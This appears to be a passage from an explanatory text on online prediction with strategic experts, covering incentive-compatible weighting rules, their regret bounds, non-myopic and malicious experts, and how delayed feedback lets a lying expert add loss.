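Suppose two experts have weight 0.5 each and losses of 0.04 and 0.36. The average loss is 0.2, so with η = 0.5 the new weights are 0.54 and 0.46, which already add up to 1. An expert's new weight falls linearly as its own loss rises, so it maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss. Under squared loss, it does this by reporting what it believes. The regret over T rounds with K experts is at most 2√(T ln K), the same order as for the ordinary rule under general losses. Under squared loss, however, the best ordinary methods keep regret to the order of ln K, so the honest rule's guarantee is weaker there. In tests on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, its regret was close to that of the ordinary rule.

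Requiring truthfulness adds more regret when the forecaster sees only the report of the expert it chose. The version of the algorithm for this case has regret on the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds, and *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) gives a lower bound on its regret. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) notes that no choice of settings can reduce the same algorithm's regret below T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constant factors, compared with 1,000 for methods whose regret grows as √T.

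These rules assume that experts care only about their weight in the next round. An expert who plans further ahead might accept a loss now for influence later. To handle such experts, *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) makes the selection partly random, and each expert's chance of a setback rises linearly with its loss. It may be simpler to tolerate a little dishonesty. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, a standard exponential-weights method run for T rounds gives experts no reason to stray from their beliefs by more than the order of 1/√T, which is about one percentage point over 10,000 rounds. A gentle penalty thus reduces both the incentive to exaggerate and the malicious expert's lasting gain.

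Rewarding honesty with weight does not help if the expert's reward comes from outside the system. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* cites the "wet bias" of some weather forecasters, who may report a 5 per cent chance of rain as 25 per cent because the public dislikes being caught in the rain. Under squared loss, this exaggeration raises their expected loss by 0.04 a day, which a forecaster may accept in exchange for popularity. A malicious expert has no interest in weight for its own sake, so the prospect of gaining weight gives it no lasting reason to be honest. The regret limit of Freeman and colleagues' rule still applies, because the proof does not depend on the experts' motives.

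### When the truth has to arrive

The methods differ in how much they must find out before they can correct anything.

| Method | What it has to observe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, fixed or shrinking penalty | The true outcome | After every round |
| Amir and colleagues' method | Feedback that is mostly true | After every round |
| Elimination rule | Reported losses and the value of C, but never the truth | Reports after every round, C beforehand |
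| Influence limiter | Alice's own rating | Whenever she rates an item |
| DSybil | Alice's verdict on the one item she chose | After she has tried it |
| Christiano's method | How every expert did for the current user | After that user's decision |
| Freeman and colleagues' rule | The true outcome | After every round |

Learning outcomes late can be almost as bad as never learning them. If the forecaster in the running example learns each outcome 100 rounds late, an expert that always lies keeps its weight of 1/2 for the first 100 rounds and adds about 45 to the forecaster's loss before the first correction. With prompt feedback, the same expert could never add more than about 1.26. Sellers who bought reviews on Amazon benefited from a similar delay, because Amazon was slow to delete them.
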